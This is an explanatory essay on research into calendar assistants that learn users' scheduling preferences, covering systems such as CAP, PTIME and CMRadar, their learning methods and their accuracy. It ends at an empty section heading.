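# What earlier calendar-assistant research teaches about learning delegated preferences

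## What does a calendar assistant need to know about its user?

A calendar assistant is a program that arranges meetings for a person or advises them on how to do it. Researchers have been building such programs since the early 1990s. Most of the difficulty lies in learning how the user likes to run a working week, well enough to make decisions for them. Finding an hour when everybody is free is a fairly small part of the work. A delegated preference is one person's preference that a program has to apply when it decides for them. Agents that run on large language models, and that can read email and write to a calendar, now face the same problem of learning these preferences.

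A secretary who knows the boss well would probably act on the request "set up a meeting with Joe next week" without asking anything, even though it leaves out a good deal. The secretary has to choose a day, an hour, a length, and a place or phone number. If the week is already full, the secretary also has to pick an existing meeting to move or cancel. The secretary must also judge whose convenience counts for more. The boss will come in early for Joe if he chairs the board, but if Joe is a summer intern, he gets whatever time is left.

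A default can fill some of these gaps. Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues (2017), in *Calendar.help*, describe an email assistant that asked new subscribers for a few standing preferences, such as their usual meeting length. It treated each missing detail as a small separate job, which software handled where possible and a paid worker handled otherwise. A default can't fill other gaps, such as whether a user will cancel or move an existing meeting to make room for a new one, which Oh and Smith (2005) call "bumping" in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*. That depends on who is coming to the existing meeting and what kind of meeting it is, so a fixed ranking of hours isn't enough to predict it. A thoughtful secretary might also keep a good hour free for an important meeting that nobody has scheduled yet. Oh and Smith left such foresight for later work and assumed that users pick whatever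 looks best at the moment.

### Facts, constraints and preferences

A secretary managing a calendar uses three kinds of knowledge: facts, such as who is free on Tuesday at ten; constraints, such as a flight that can't be moved; and preferences, which are what the user would rather have when several options are possible. A program can look up most of the facts. It has more trouble with constraints and preferences, because a calendar entry doesn't show which of them it reflects. For example, "gym, 5 pm" might be a paid session with a trainer or a vague intention to exercise.

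The line between a constraint and a preference is not sharp. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, give the example of a meeting with Bob that must end before a seminar starts. One user will treat that as absolute, while another will happily miss the first ten minutes of the seminar. The researchers' assistant, PTIME, therefore attached a function to each constraint that could be relaxed. The function's shape recorded how far and in what way the constraint could be relaxed, and its height recorded how much the constraint mattered. A "hard" constraint is then the extreme case, where the user accepts no relaxation.

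A user's preferences matter most when no schedule satisfies the request. The literature calls such a request over-constrained, and the assistant has to work out which part of it to relax. In an example from *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007), Alice asks for ninety minutes with Bob and Chris next Tuesday afternoon, when the three share no free time. Some people would settle for sixty minutes that afternoon, but Alice would rather have the full ninety on Tuesday morning. The facts and the request are the same in both cases but the right answer is different, so an assistant that has only the facts has to guess.

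To find out what people weigh in such cases, the same team interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at their own institute, SRI International in California, and had them keep a record of their meeting requests for a week. The factors that came up were:

- the importance of the meeting, and of the person to the meeting
- its urgency
- how interesting it was
- relationships with the host and the other participants
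- the disturbance to other meetings
- how often the meeting had already moved
- the preferences of everyone involved

People considered broadly the same factors but differed considerably in how much weight they gave each one. Some preferences depended on personal circumstances, such as avoiding Friday afternoon meetings because of childcare or late meetings on carpool days. All the participants worked at a single research institute, so the list of factors may be incomplete for a hospital or a sales team. The differences in weighting are more informative because they appeared even among colleagues.

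### Where the preferences come from

The 2007 paper by Berry and colleagues gives several reasons why asking users about their preferences has limited value. A user may know a preference but not bother to enter it. She may not know it, or may be unable to express it in the form the program requires. The preferences people state can also contradict one another. When that happened, PTIME loosened or dropped some of them until the rest were consistent. It did so without consulting the user because its designers judged that the extra confusion would outweigh any benefit. The most serious problem is that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and can even create new ones.

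The SRI team settled on seven criteria for judging a schedule, including duration, location, participants and overlaps. These criteria interact. For example, a shortened meeting may be fine with one colleague and useless with another. A model that gives a weight to each criterion and each pair of criteria needs 7 + 21 = 28 weights, which hardly anyone could state. The preferences users can state can also go out of date as their jobs and habits change, a problem known as preference drift.

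Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, compared three ways for a program to get this knowledge. One is for the user to program it in. Their example was Oval, a system where people wrote their own rules for sorting incoming mail. Users had to notice that a rule would help, take the trouble to create it, write it in an abstract language, and revise it whenever their habits changed. People who want help with their calendars usually lack the time for this.

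Alternatively, the developer can build the knowledge into the assistant. Maes and Kozierok pointed to UCEgo, which advised Unix users from a large, hand-built store of facts about the operating system. For a calendar, a programmer would have to decide in advance how long meetings last and which afternoons people dislike. This takes a lot of engineering, very little of which carries over to the next application, and the knowledge stays fixed however badly it fits the user.

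The remaining option, which Maes and Kozierok favoured, is preference learning, in which the program estimates what a person prefers from that person's actions, choices, corrections or statements. They said this can work only when a user's behaviour repeats, since otherwise there is no pattern to find. The behaviour must also differ between users, since otherwise the developer could build it in once for everybody. Calendars seem to meet both conditions, with their weekly meetings and carpool days, though a one-off crisis meeting does not repeat.

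Learning from behaviour relies on revealed preference, an idea Oh and Smith took from economics, which holds that people's choices show what they want. This inference is unreliable for calendars. A user with a nearly full week proposes the hour that is left, even though she may well hate it, and a junior employee accepts the director's proposed time whether or not he likes it.

In practice, systems combine the three sources. The learning agent that Maes and Kozierok built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described every situation with thirty-two details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. Programmers chose these details by hand, so the agent could learn that a user disliked late meetings on carpool days only if at least one of the details differed on those days. PTIME first had users sort criteria by importance in a set of panels, then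 refined the result by learning from their later choices.

### How much of the job to hand over

How much an assistant needs to know about its user depends on what it does with the knowledge. The most modest form of help is to suggest details as the user enters a meeting. For a meeting with Joe, the program might offer "thirty minutes" or "Joe's office". Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that read an email mentioning a meeting, guessed the date and time, and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. A bad guess of this kind usually needs only one correction.

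An assistant that proposes whole schedules has to know how the user trades one thing against another. In a sample dialogue from the SRI team, a user named Helen asks for a group meeting early next week and nothing fits. PTIME offers her four ways out:

- meet on Monday without Bob
- meet on Tuesday and overlap the seminar
- meet on Monday and put a report deadline at risk
- meet on Tuesday and move her meeting with the boss

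Helen replies that she doesn't mind some overlaps and asks for more options like that one. An ordinary appointment form would probably have no place to enter that preference, and she may not have thought about it until she saw the list.

Assistants can also negotiate with other people, or with other people's assistants, while the user does something else. In *Agent-based Meeting Scheduling*, Jennings and Jackson described an early design where each user's desktop agent held that user's preferences and commitments and bargained with the other agents over a time. Such an agent needs to know more than which hours its user prefers. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) add in *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation* that it must recognise when acting alone is possible or preferable, and that it must keep the trust of its negotiating partners as well as its user's. Those partners may notice a mistake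 before the user does.

In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the program can take the next step in a shared task. Hearst's *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* describes a flexible strategy in which each side contributes what it is best suited to do when that is most useful. LookOut is a simple case in which the user could click an icon to call up the program, or the program could open the calendar unprompted.

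Adjustable autonomy concerns who makes a decision, which is separate from who acts next. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe define it as an agent varying its own autonomy by passing decisions to others, typically its user, in key situations. A handover in either direction is called a transfer of control. The difficulty, they write, is that the user often has better information, but interrupting the user is disruptive and the user may not answer. PTIME's designers wanted flexibility in both who decides and who acts next. At each decision point in arranging a meeting, the program could choose for itself, ask, postpone the choice or do something else, and the designers planned for it to ask less as it learned more.

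### Open and closed scheduling

The people a user wants to meet also have preferences, and what an assistant can find out about them depends on where they work. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) distinguishes two settings. In a closed system, such as a single company, the organisation imposes the scheduling method, keeps one complete calendar for everybody, and expects people to attend if they can. In an open system, individuals control their own time and have no obligations to each other, so they may refuse to meet or keep their calendars private.

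Closed systems are much easier to analyse. Ephrati and colleagues gave each user a budget of "convenience points" to spread over possible times, then chose the time with the highest total. This makes sense only if somebody controls the supply of points and a point means roughly the same thing to everyone. They accept that adding points makes a schedule worth 0 to one person and 11 to another better than a schedule worth 5 to each, though not everyone would like that result. Multiplying the scores, an approach due to the mathematician John Nash, would reverse the choice. Once stated preferences decide the outcome, people also have a reason to exaggerate them, and the three mechanisms in the paper are meant to remove that reason.

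The MIT group gave a different answer to the question of whose convenience counts. In the design of Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, the agents first exchange lists of free times. Each agent then rates every candidate time from 0 to 100 on its user's behalf, and rates the importance of each other participant from −100 to +100. The convenience of a time *t<sub>k</sub>* is

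$$C(t_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ik}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_{ji}$$

where *r<sub>ik</sub>* is person *i*'s rating of that time and *q<sub>ji</sub>* is how important person *j* considers person *i*. Each person's wishes therefore count in proportion to how much the others think that person matters.

Suppose the user rates Joe's importance at 90 and Joe rates the user's at 30. The user rates Tuesday 90 and Wednesday 20, while Joe rates them 30 and 60. Simple addition favours Tuesday, by 120 to 80. The weighted formula gives Tuesday 90 × 30 + 30 × 90 = 5,400 and Wednesday 20 × 30 + 60 × 90 = 6,000, so it favours Wednesday, the day Joe prefers. Oddly, if the others rated a participant's importance below zero, the formula would push the meeting towards hours that participant dislikes.

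A scheme like this works only if every participant runs the software and lets it share ratings. The SRI team that designed PTIME observed that organisations rarely adopt such closed systems, because people seldom live in a truly closed environment and want more personal control over their calendars. They designed PTIME for open settings, where someone may decline a meeting without disclosing that they have declined.

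### The main systems, in order

- 1992: CAP, the Calendar Apprentice of Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University, learned rules from a user's past meetings and suggested values for the details of new ones.
- 1992–93: The MIT agent compared each new meeting invitation with remembered ones and predicted how its user would respond.
- 1999: LookOut, at Microsoft Research, estimated from the text of an email whether the reader would want to schedule something, and then waited, asked or opened the calendar.
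- 2000: Electric Elves, which according to Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2001), in *Electric Elves*, ran around the clock from 1 June at a research institute of the University of Southern California, gave each user a software proxy that could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user for presentations.
- 2003: RADAR, a five-year Carnegie Mellon project with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out to help office workers with email, scheduling and the allocation of resources, on what Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), in *RADAR*, describe as the model of a trusted human assistant.
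- 2004: CMRadar, also at Carnegie Mellon, gave each user an agent that managed the calendar and negotiated meeting times with other users' agents.
- 2005: PTIME, the time-management part of SRI's larger assistant CALO, which DARPA also funded, proposed candidate schedules and learned from the ones its user picked.
- 2015–16: Calendar.help, from Microsoft Research, took requests by email in field trials and combined automation with human workers to carry them out.

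## How much did assistants learn by watching their users?

CAP went into routine use in June 1991, when a secretary at Carnegie Mellon began using it to manage a faculty member's meetings. It worked mainly as a calendar editor. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP suggested a location, duration, day of the week and start time, and the secretary either kept each value or typed in another. CAP stored the meeting with its final values as a training example. Researchers call this implicit feedback because it comes from ordinary use, without anyone stopping to teach the program.

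An accepted suggestion is weaker evidence than an overridden one. A user who types "60" over a suggested "30" clearly wants an hour, but one who leaves the "30" may want thirty minutes, may not care, or may not have looked. CAP counted all of these as the same kind of example, so some of its training data probably recorded its own earlier guesses. PTIME later got a fuller comparison by having users choose from a ranked list of schedules. CAP was also learning the faculty member's preferences secondhand, through the secretary's idea of them, though that may be the right thing to learn for a program meant to do part of a secretary's job.

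### From meetings to rules

CAP described each meeting by a fixed set of features. *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) reprints one record from CAP's data, for a meeting with one computer science faculty member from outside the user's research group, held in room DH4301c and not at lunchtime. CAP used twelve features to predict a meeting's location, eleven for its duration, fifteen for its start time and sixteen for its day of the week.

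Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994), in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, describe how CAP relearned its rules every night. It took the latest 180 meetings, set 60 of them aside, and grew a decision tree from the other 120. A decision tree sorts meetings by one feature at a time, for instance by whether there is a single attendee and then by that person's department, until most of the meetings in each group share the same value. The method CAP used, ID3, picks at each step the feature that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

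$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the group's meetings that have the *i*-th value. A group with only one value has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two values has an entropy of 1.

To take made-up numbers, suppose that five of ten meetings lasted thirty minutes and five lasted sixty, so the entropy is 1. Six of the ten had a single attendee, and five of those six lasted thirty minutes. The four larger meetings all lasted an hour. The entropy of the six is

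$$-\tfrac{5}{6}\log_2\tfrac{5}{6}-\tfrac{1}{6}\log_2\tfrac{1}{6}\approx 0.65$$

and the entropy of the four is 0. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39, so splitting on "single attendee" reduces the entropy by 0.61. If splitting on "lunchtime" left two groups that were each still half short and half long, the entropy would stay at 1 and ID3 would have no reason to use that feature.

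CAP then turned each path through the tree into an if–then rule, removed unnecessary conditions, and tested the resulting rules on the 60 meetings it had set aside. It added the new rules to those from earlier nights in a single list sorted by accuracy. To make a suggestion for a new meeting, CAP used the highest-ranked rule that applied.

Most of these rules were short. Blum, whose own program learned from the same calendars, gives a typical-length example that says a meeting with one person from the ECE department (electrical and computer engineering) lasts thirty minutes. A user can read a rule like this and see where the suggestion came from. Suppose, again with invented counts, that CAP found this rule in twelve training meetings and it was right for nine of them, or 75%. On the meetings set aside, it might then be right for four out of six, or 67%, which is the fairer figure because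 the tree never used those meetings. If the rule was right for only three of the next ten meetings, its record since training would fall to seven out of sixteen, or 44%, and a rule with a better record would replace it.

In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) reported that the learned rules performed about as well as hand-written ones on the two meeting features his group had tested by then. This result favoured learning because hand-written rules need upkeep.

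### How often CAP was right

Mitchell and colleagues measured CAP on the calendars of two faculty members, users A and B. On average, its suggestion exactly matched the final value 47% of the time. Always suggesting the user's most common value would have been right 24% of the time, so learning roughly doubled the accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 31% for the start times of user B's meetings to 69% for their durations, and it dropped at semester boundaries.

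The researchers produced these figures by replaying the stored meetings through an improved version of the learner, so the figures describe suggestions that neither user saw. Replay is a reasonable way to measure prediction, but it can't show how people would have responded to the better suggestions. For example, a user who left "30" unchanged in 1992 might not have changed "45" either.

An exact match is also a strict standard. Suppose two o'clock and three o'clock suit a user equally well and she picks one more or less at random. A program that knew her preferences perfectly would still match her choice only half the time, or a quarter of the time with four equally good hours. This probably lowers scores most for start times, because a free afternoon has many interchangeable hours, while most meetings have one or two natural lengths. So the 31% score for user B's start times could reflect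 either poor knowledge of the user or fairly good knowledge of a user who was often indifferent.

### A better learner on the same meetings

Some of the errors came from CAP's learning method. The CAP project released its data, 1,685 meetings from two years of Tom Mitchell's calendar (user A) and 554 from the second user's. Blum, a colleague of Mitchell's at Carnegie Mellon, ran a version of Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, published in 1988, on this data.

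This version keeps a predictor for every pair of conditions that has come up, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student". Each predictor stores the outcomes from the last five times both conditions held, and proposes the most common one. For a new meeting, the predictors whose conditions apply take a weighted vote. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. Its weight halves when it is wrong, and grows by half when it is right but the overall vote is wrong. When Blum instead increased a predictor's weight for every correct answer, accuracy fell.

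The table gives the percentage of exact matches in his comparison. (His figure for user B's start times under CAP is a point higher than the one CAP's designers reported.)

| Detail | CAP, user A | Winnow, user A | CAP, user B | Winnow, user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64 | 75 | 33 | 71 |
| Duration | 63 | 71 | 69 | 73 |
| Start time | 34 | 51 | 32 | 58 |
| Day of week | 50 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
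| Average | 53 | 63 | 43 | 62 |

The biggest difference is in predicting user B's locations, where accuracy rose from 33% with CAP to 71% with Winnow. User B's meeting places were therefore easier to predict than they appeared from CAP's results. The gap between the two users also nearly disappears with Winnow, so most of it came from CAP's method.

Part of Winnow's gain over CAP came from timing. Winnow updated itself after every meeting, while CAP's slower methods updated only overnight. When Blum limited Winnow to end-of-day updates, its average fell from 63% to 59% for user A and from 62% to 56% for user B. Immediate updating accounts for about four of the ten points gained for user A and six of the nineteen for user B. It presumably helped because people often enter several related meetings in one sitting, and CAP would repeat a mistake across them until its nightly update.

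Giving Winnow a longer list of 34 features, instead of the subsets CAP's designers had selected, raised the averages slightly, to 65% and 63%. That was the best average in the comparison. The remaining errors likely came from some mixture of ties between equally good options, facts missing from the data, and habits that had changed.

All these percentages measure accuracy on one detail at a time, so they overstate how well a program would do at booking a whole meeting. CAP, for instance, used the day of the week to help predict the start time, and in the tests it had the correct day. A program working alone would have only its own guess. If the errors on the four details were independent, CAP's figures for user A would mean it got all four right in about 7% of meetings (0.64 × 0.63 × 0.34 × 0.50). The errors are surely not independent, so the true share is probably higher, but it can't be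 higher than 34%, the score for start times alone.

### Preference drift

Preference drift makes older examples misleading, and at a university it tends to happen all at once, when a new semester brings new courses. A professor who was free on Tuesday mornings in the autumn may be teaching then in the spring. Some of these changes reflect new obligations rather than new preferences. If the department moves a seminar to Friday, the user may dislike Fridays as much as ever, but the calendar records both kinds of change in the same way, and CAP could not tell them apart.

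To limit the influence of outdated meetings, CAP learned only from the latest 180, a number its designers chose because it worked well in trials. User A had 1,685 meetings over two years, or about sixteen a week, so 180 meetings covered about eleven weeks. A month into a new semester, roughly 110 of the 180 would still date from before it began. A shorter window would drop old meetings sooner but leave fewer examples to learn from.

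Blum thought a single window for everything was the wrong design. It discards rare but useful events, such as the meetings of a twice-yearly committee, and adapts slowly to small changes. Winnow's predictors each keep their own last five cases. If a weekly seminar moves from Monday to Friday, the predictor for that seminar changes its answer after three mistakes. The predictor for the twice-yearly committee keeps the last few meetings, however long ago they were.

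He also found some evidence that drift in the calendars did not change which features were useful for prediction. In a related algorithm, he let the program permanently discard predictors that did badly. With a cautious cut-off, it predicted user A's days of the week correctly 55.8% of the time with or without the discarding. If the features that mattered had changed from one semester to the next, discarding predictors should have made later predictions worse. It seems that the name of a seminar, for example, remained a good guide, while the hour and room that went with the name changed.

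In *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (2007), Kolter and Maloof used user A's calendar to test a method designed for drift. It keeps a group of learners, reduces the weight of those that make mistakes, and adds a new learner when the group's combined prediction is wrong. Each learner was a naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent when combining their evidence. The group averaged about 55% over the four details. A single naive Bayes learner that never discarded anything averaged 52%, close to CAP's 53% with its window.

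The same method helped far more in predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall, where it raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. The gain of under three points on the calendar suggests that drift caused only a modest part of the errors there, at least among those this kind of learner could fix. Kolter and Maloof attributed their shortfall against Blum's results to the learners inside the group, because pairs of features suited the calendar better than all the features together. Their calendar data came from one professor, though, and a salesperson's calendar could drift quite differently.

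### When learning pays

From their experience with CAP, Mitchell and colleagues drew four conditions for a learning assistant to be worthwhile:

- The program is useful before it has learned anything.
- Its users can tolerate mistakes.
- It learns faster than the users' preferences change.
- It can observe most of what drives the users' choices.

CAP met the first condition by being a working calendar. A program that learns from use needs people to use it during the weeks when its suggestions are poor, so they need another reason to use it. The secretary had to enter meetings anyway, and entering them in CAP produced the training examples.

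The second condition explains how people could use an assistant every day when it was wrong more often than right. Users could easily correct its wrong suggestions, and it could make fewer of them by offering a suggestion only when it had a reliable rule. If it had sent out invitations by itself, the same error rate would have made it unusable.

For the third condition, the researchers estimated that CAP needed one to two months to learn, while preferences stayed stable for about four months, roughly a semester. If most of the relearning has to happen again each semester, the user spends between a quarter and half of the time with an assistant that hasn't caught up. There would be less to relearn if some preferences, such as the usual length of a student meeting, lasted beyond a semester. Because CAP learns from each meeting, someone with fewer meetings would wait longer, and for a larger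 share of the semester.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. The record that Blum reprints doesn't include when the other person was free, which must determine many start times. It also doesn't show whether the user was tired of the other person or had a grant application due. A better algorithm can't recover a reason that left no trace in the data. This may partly explain why every method in the comparison did worst on start times for user A, though ties between equally good hours would produce the same pattern.

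### Past cases in place of rules

CAP filled in the details of a meeting that the user had already decided to hold, whereas the MIT agent, built by Kozierok and Maes, predicted whether the user would accept an invitation, decline it, ask for another time, or move something else to make room. The MIT agent stored each situation, described by 32 features, together with the action the user took. It handled a new invitation by looking up the most similar stored situations rather than by applying rules.

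The agent used the user's past actions to compute how similar two situations were. For each feature, it treated two values as close if they had often gone with the same action. If a user treated invitations from Ann and Raj alike, the distance between "Ann" and "Raj" was small, whatever their job titles. The agent then weighted each feature by how well its current value had predicted the user's actions. If a user always accepted the director's invitations but responded unpredictably to everyone else's, the agent would give the sender's identity a heavy weight when the director wrote and a light one otherwise. The distance between two situations was the sum of the weighted distances for all the features.

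The five nearest past situations then voted, and closer ones counted for more. The score for an action was

$$\text{score}=\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{d_s}$$

where *S* is the set of situations among the five in which the user took that action, and *d<sub>s</sub>* is each one's distance from the new invitation. Suppose the user declined in two of the five, at distances 2 and 4, and accepted in the other three, at distances 5, 5 and 10. Declining scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and accepting scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The agent predicts that the user will decline, even though three of the five cases point the other way. It also attached a confidence figure to the prediction, which depended on how close the cases were and how well they agreed.

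Kozierok and Maes argued that their approach could predict better than CAP's because it kept the details of past examples, which are lost when examples are turned into rules. Later work on CAP's data gives this some indirect support. Winnow's predictors did well partly because each one kept a short memory of particular cases, although Winnow also depended on learning which pairs of conditions to trust, which is a kind of generalisation. Storing cases also let the agent explain a suggestion by showing the user a similar earlier meeting and what she had done about it.

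The agent could use new examples for prediction at once, but it recalculated distances and feature weights overnight because that took much longer. To cope with drift, it deleted the oldest example whenever its memory was full, which has the same weakness as CAP's window. Kozierok and Maes considered letting old examples fade gradually. They also wanted users to be able to tell the agent when their recent behaviour would no longer be a good guide. A professor could do that in ten seconds at the start of a semester and prevent weeks of mistakes.

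### Asking why a prediction was wrong

After a wrong prediction, the MIT agent explained its reasoning and, unlike CAP, let the user say whether it had given too much or too little importance to a person or topic. It kept a rating for each colleague and each keyword in meeting descriptions. All ratings started neutral, and the user's answer moved the relevant one up or down.

The size of the change depended on how far the prediction had missed. Kozierok and Maes ordered the possible actions from negative to positive:

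- very negative: declining outright
- moderately negative: asking for a different time
- moderately positive: accepting
- very positive: cancelling or moving another meeting in order to attend

If the agent expected a refusal but the user cleared the afternoon "because it's the president", the president's rating rose more than it would have for a simple acceptance.

A single correction of this sort could affect every later meeting that involved Ann, whereas another stored example helps mainly with similar invitations. The agents also used the ratings to negotiate group meeting times. A user who explained that she had accepted because Ann was important therefore also gave Ann's convenience more influence over when the group met, which she might not have expected.

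The corrections covered only people and topics. A parent who declined a Friday meeting because of childcare could not give that reason, so the agent had to work it out from further examples. Maes and Kozierok describe a more direct way to instruct such agents, using email as an illustration. The user makes up an example, such as a message with only the sender filled in, and shows the agent what to do with it. The agent stores the example with the other features left open, so it matches any message from that sender. They had not settled how much weight to give invented examples relative to real ones.

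### A test on simulated people

Kozierok and Maes tested the scheduling agent on simulated data to cover several months of meetings quickly. They invented eight synthetic users, meaning simulated people whose preferences the experimenter sets: a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates. Each had a regular timetable and preferred kinds of meeting time, most of them modelled on real people. The researchers then wrote a series of meeting requests, worked out how each person would respond, and gave the agents both the requests and the responses.

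The agents' errors became much rarer with time, not counting each agent's first five predictions, which the researchers left out of their plots as essentially random. The agents' confidence rose for correct predictions and stayed low for most of the wrong ones. The users with the most idiosyncratic habits were the hardest to learn. One user with unusual preferences disliked fixed weekly meetings, so she kept sending her agent similar one-off requests. This gave the agent more practice, and it learned her habits more easily than their complexity would suggest.

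Twice during the test, the agents had to find an hour for the whole group within a single week. The first hour they found was convenient for everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand confirmed that no available hour would have suited everybody better.

These results show that the method can recover preferences that somebody has written down. Mood never affected the simulated users' decisions, and most of what did was probably among the 32 features, since the same researchers designed both. Neither is guaranteed with a real user. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the learning, and had begun trying the agent on users in their own office. The results also can't be compared with CAP's 47%, because the researchers plotted individual predictions without giving an overall percentage, and choosing among a handful of responses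 is easier than predicting the exact hour or room.

The random first predictions are a problem for any assistant that learns from only one person. The MIT group soon tried to solve this for email in *Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994), which let a new agent consult other users' agents while tracking how much to trust each one. The new agent could then make accurate, confident predictions as soon as it was switched on, and experienced agents could use the same method to fill gaps in what they had learned. This works only where people behave alike. A new calendar agent might learn from the others that most people in the department accept the director's invitations, but it's unlikely to learn one user's carpool days that way.

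## What did assistants learn when users chose among proposed schedules?

CAP predicted one detail of a meeting at a time, and any prediction that differed from the calendar counted as a mistake. Two later projects, CMRadar at Carnegie Mellon and PTIME at SRI, built programs that evaluated whole schedules. Each schedule consisted of the new meeting's time, length, place and participants, along with any changes needed to existing meetings. The programs tried to rank the possible schedules as the user would.

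This is a fairer test than CAP's, because a list can include several hours that suit the user equally well. A ranking can also capture trade-offs that predicting each field separately misses. For example, thirty minutes may usually be too short for a project meeting but right this week if that's the only way everyone can attend.

The assistant also gets more information from the user's response. When someone picks Tuesday at ten from a list of five, the assistant can record the four alternatives she turned down. CAP had no record of what else its user had considered.

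### One choice, several comparisons

Pairwise preference learning treats a choice as a set of comparisons between two options. When a user picks one schedule from a list of five, the assistant gets four comparisons, one between the chosen schedule and each of the others. It doesn't learn how she would rank those other four schedules.

To use the comparisons, the program describes each schedule by a set of numbers, its features, and gives the schedule a score:

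$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n$$

The *x*'s are the features and the *w*'s are weights, which the program has to learn. If the user picks schedule A over schedule B, the weights should give A the higher score.

Gervasio, Iba and Langley (1999), in *Learning User Evaluation Functions for Adaptive Scheduling Assistance*, describe INCA, a scheduling assistant that learned from users' choices among proposed schedules. When INCA's weights ranked two schedules wrongly, a perceptron-type algorithm moved the weights towards the features of the schedule the user chose and away from those of the one she rejected. The researchers tested INCA on four types of synthetic user, who differed in how they valued schedules and how much advice they gave.

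PLIANT, the part of PTIME that learned preferences, used a support vector machine. This method looks for weights that get the comparisons right with some room to spare. In its standard form it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+K\sum_k \xi_k$$

subject, for every comparison *k* in which the user chose A over B, to

$$w\cdot(x_A-x_B)\ge 1-\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\ge 0$$

The first term keeps the weights small, so a weight grows only if the user's choices require it. Each *ξ<sub>k</sub>* is the amount by which a comparison falls short of the margin, and *K* sets the penalty for falling short. People contradict themselves, and if the program didn't allow shortfalls, a single odd choice could leave it with no solution.

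As an invented example, suppose there are two features, whether the meeting is in the morning and whether it is next to another meeting, which leaves longer free periods in the rest of the day. The program offers a morning meeting on its own (1, 0), an afternoon meeting next to another (0, 1) and an afternoon meeting on its own (0, 0). The user chooses the first. Comparing it with each of the others gives the constraints *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1 and *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for mornings and 0 for adjacency.

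The next week her mornings are full, and she picks an afternoon slot next to another meeting over an isolated one. That adds the condition *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, and the smallest weights become 2 and 1. The two choices are evidence that she likes both morning meetings and adjacent meetings, and cares more about mornings.

PLIANT's real features at this stage all concerned time. *A Personalized Time Management Assistant* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues) lists among them the day of the week, the start time and the fragmentation of the schedule. PLIANT could therefore learn that a user hated having her afternoons broken up, but not that she would rather shorten a meeting by half an hour than hold it without Bob.

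The comparisons are less reliable when users don't read all the options. Berry and colleagues suspected that some of their users had taken the first acceptable schedule on the list instead of the best one. If a user stops reading at the second option and chooses it, she has compared it only with the first, but the program will record that she also prefers it to all the options below. A choice from near the bottom of the list is probably better evidence, because she has likely read the options above it.

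### What a cancelled meeting implies

In Oh and Smith's design, CMRadar learned from the way its user ordinarily arranged meetings, without showing her a list of options. The program recorded what she did, identified what else she could have done, and paired each alternative with her actual choice. This yields comparisons without any extra effort from the user, but it assumes she had the alternatives in mind, which is much less certain when nobody has shown them to her.

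Oh and Smith separated simple preferences, which concern one thing such as the hour of the day, from complex ones that combine several. For the hour of the day, they counted the user's actions as votes and gave less weight to votes that circumstances might have forced on her:

- An hour that the user proposed earned a vote equal to 1 minus the share of her calendar that was already full. The same proposal therefore counted 0.8 in a week that was one-fifth full and 0.1 in a week that was nine-tenths full.
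- An hour that was free but that she refused earned a full vote against.
- An hour at which she agreed to meet earned a vote that also depended on the rank of the person who had called the meeting. Oh and Smith assumed that people reveal their preferences more truthfully when they deal with someone junior to them.

The program then averaged each hour with its neighbours, assuming that someone who likes ten o'clock won't hate half past ten. These corrections are crude, but they address full calendars and senior colleagues, both of which make revealed preference unreliable.

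To test the method, Oh and Smith simulated a four-person organisation and scheduled the same new series of meetings three times, using the simulated user's true preferences, the learned preferences and random preferences. They scored each finished calendar by the true preferences, averaged over its meetings. The calendar made with the learned preferences scored within 0.04 of the one made with the true preferences, with 95% confidence, and significantly better than the one made with random preferences.

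The second experiment concerned bumping. Suppose a user has five meetings and cancels one to make room for a new one. The program infers that the cancelled meeting mattered less to her than the new one, and no more than any of the four she kept. Oh and Smith stored each of these five comparisons in both orders, giving ten training examples, because their learning methods did not automatically treat "A matters more than B" and "B matters less than A" as the same fact.

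They tried five methods on these examples. After 10 to 15 bumping decisions, the best ones picked the same meeting as the simulated user in about 90% of the test cases. In about half of the rest, they picked a meeting that the user would have been almost as willing to have bumped. A support vector machine did best overall. With five features, its error rate on single comparisons fell below 10%, compared with about 20% for a decision tree, the kind of method CAP had used.

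The 90% came from a much easier problem than CAP's 47%. The simulated user always ranked her meetings by the same weighted sum, and the researchers gave the program the value she placed on each feature, so it only had to learn how to combine them. The weighted sum may also explain why the decision tree did poorly, because a tree that splits on one feature at a time needs many splits to imitate a sum. With a real user, the program would have to learn the values as well, from the same noisy actions.

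*groupTime* (Brzozowski, Carattini and colleagues, 2006) had everyone invited to a meeting rate possible times by preference instead of marking each hour free or busy. This left people some plausible deniability, since someone who dislikes Friday afternoons can rate them poorly without claiming another engagement. The design also put social pressure on people to answer honestly. Machine learning predicted their responses so they had less to fill in.

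### Choosing which schedules to show

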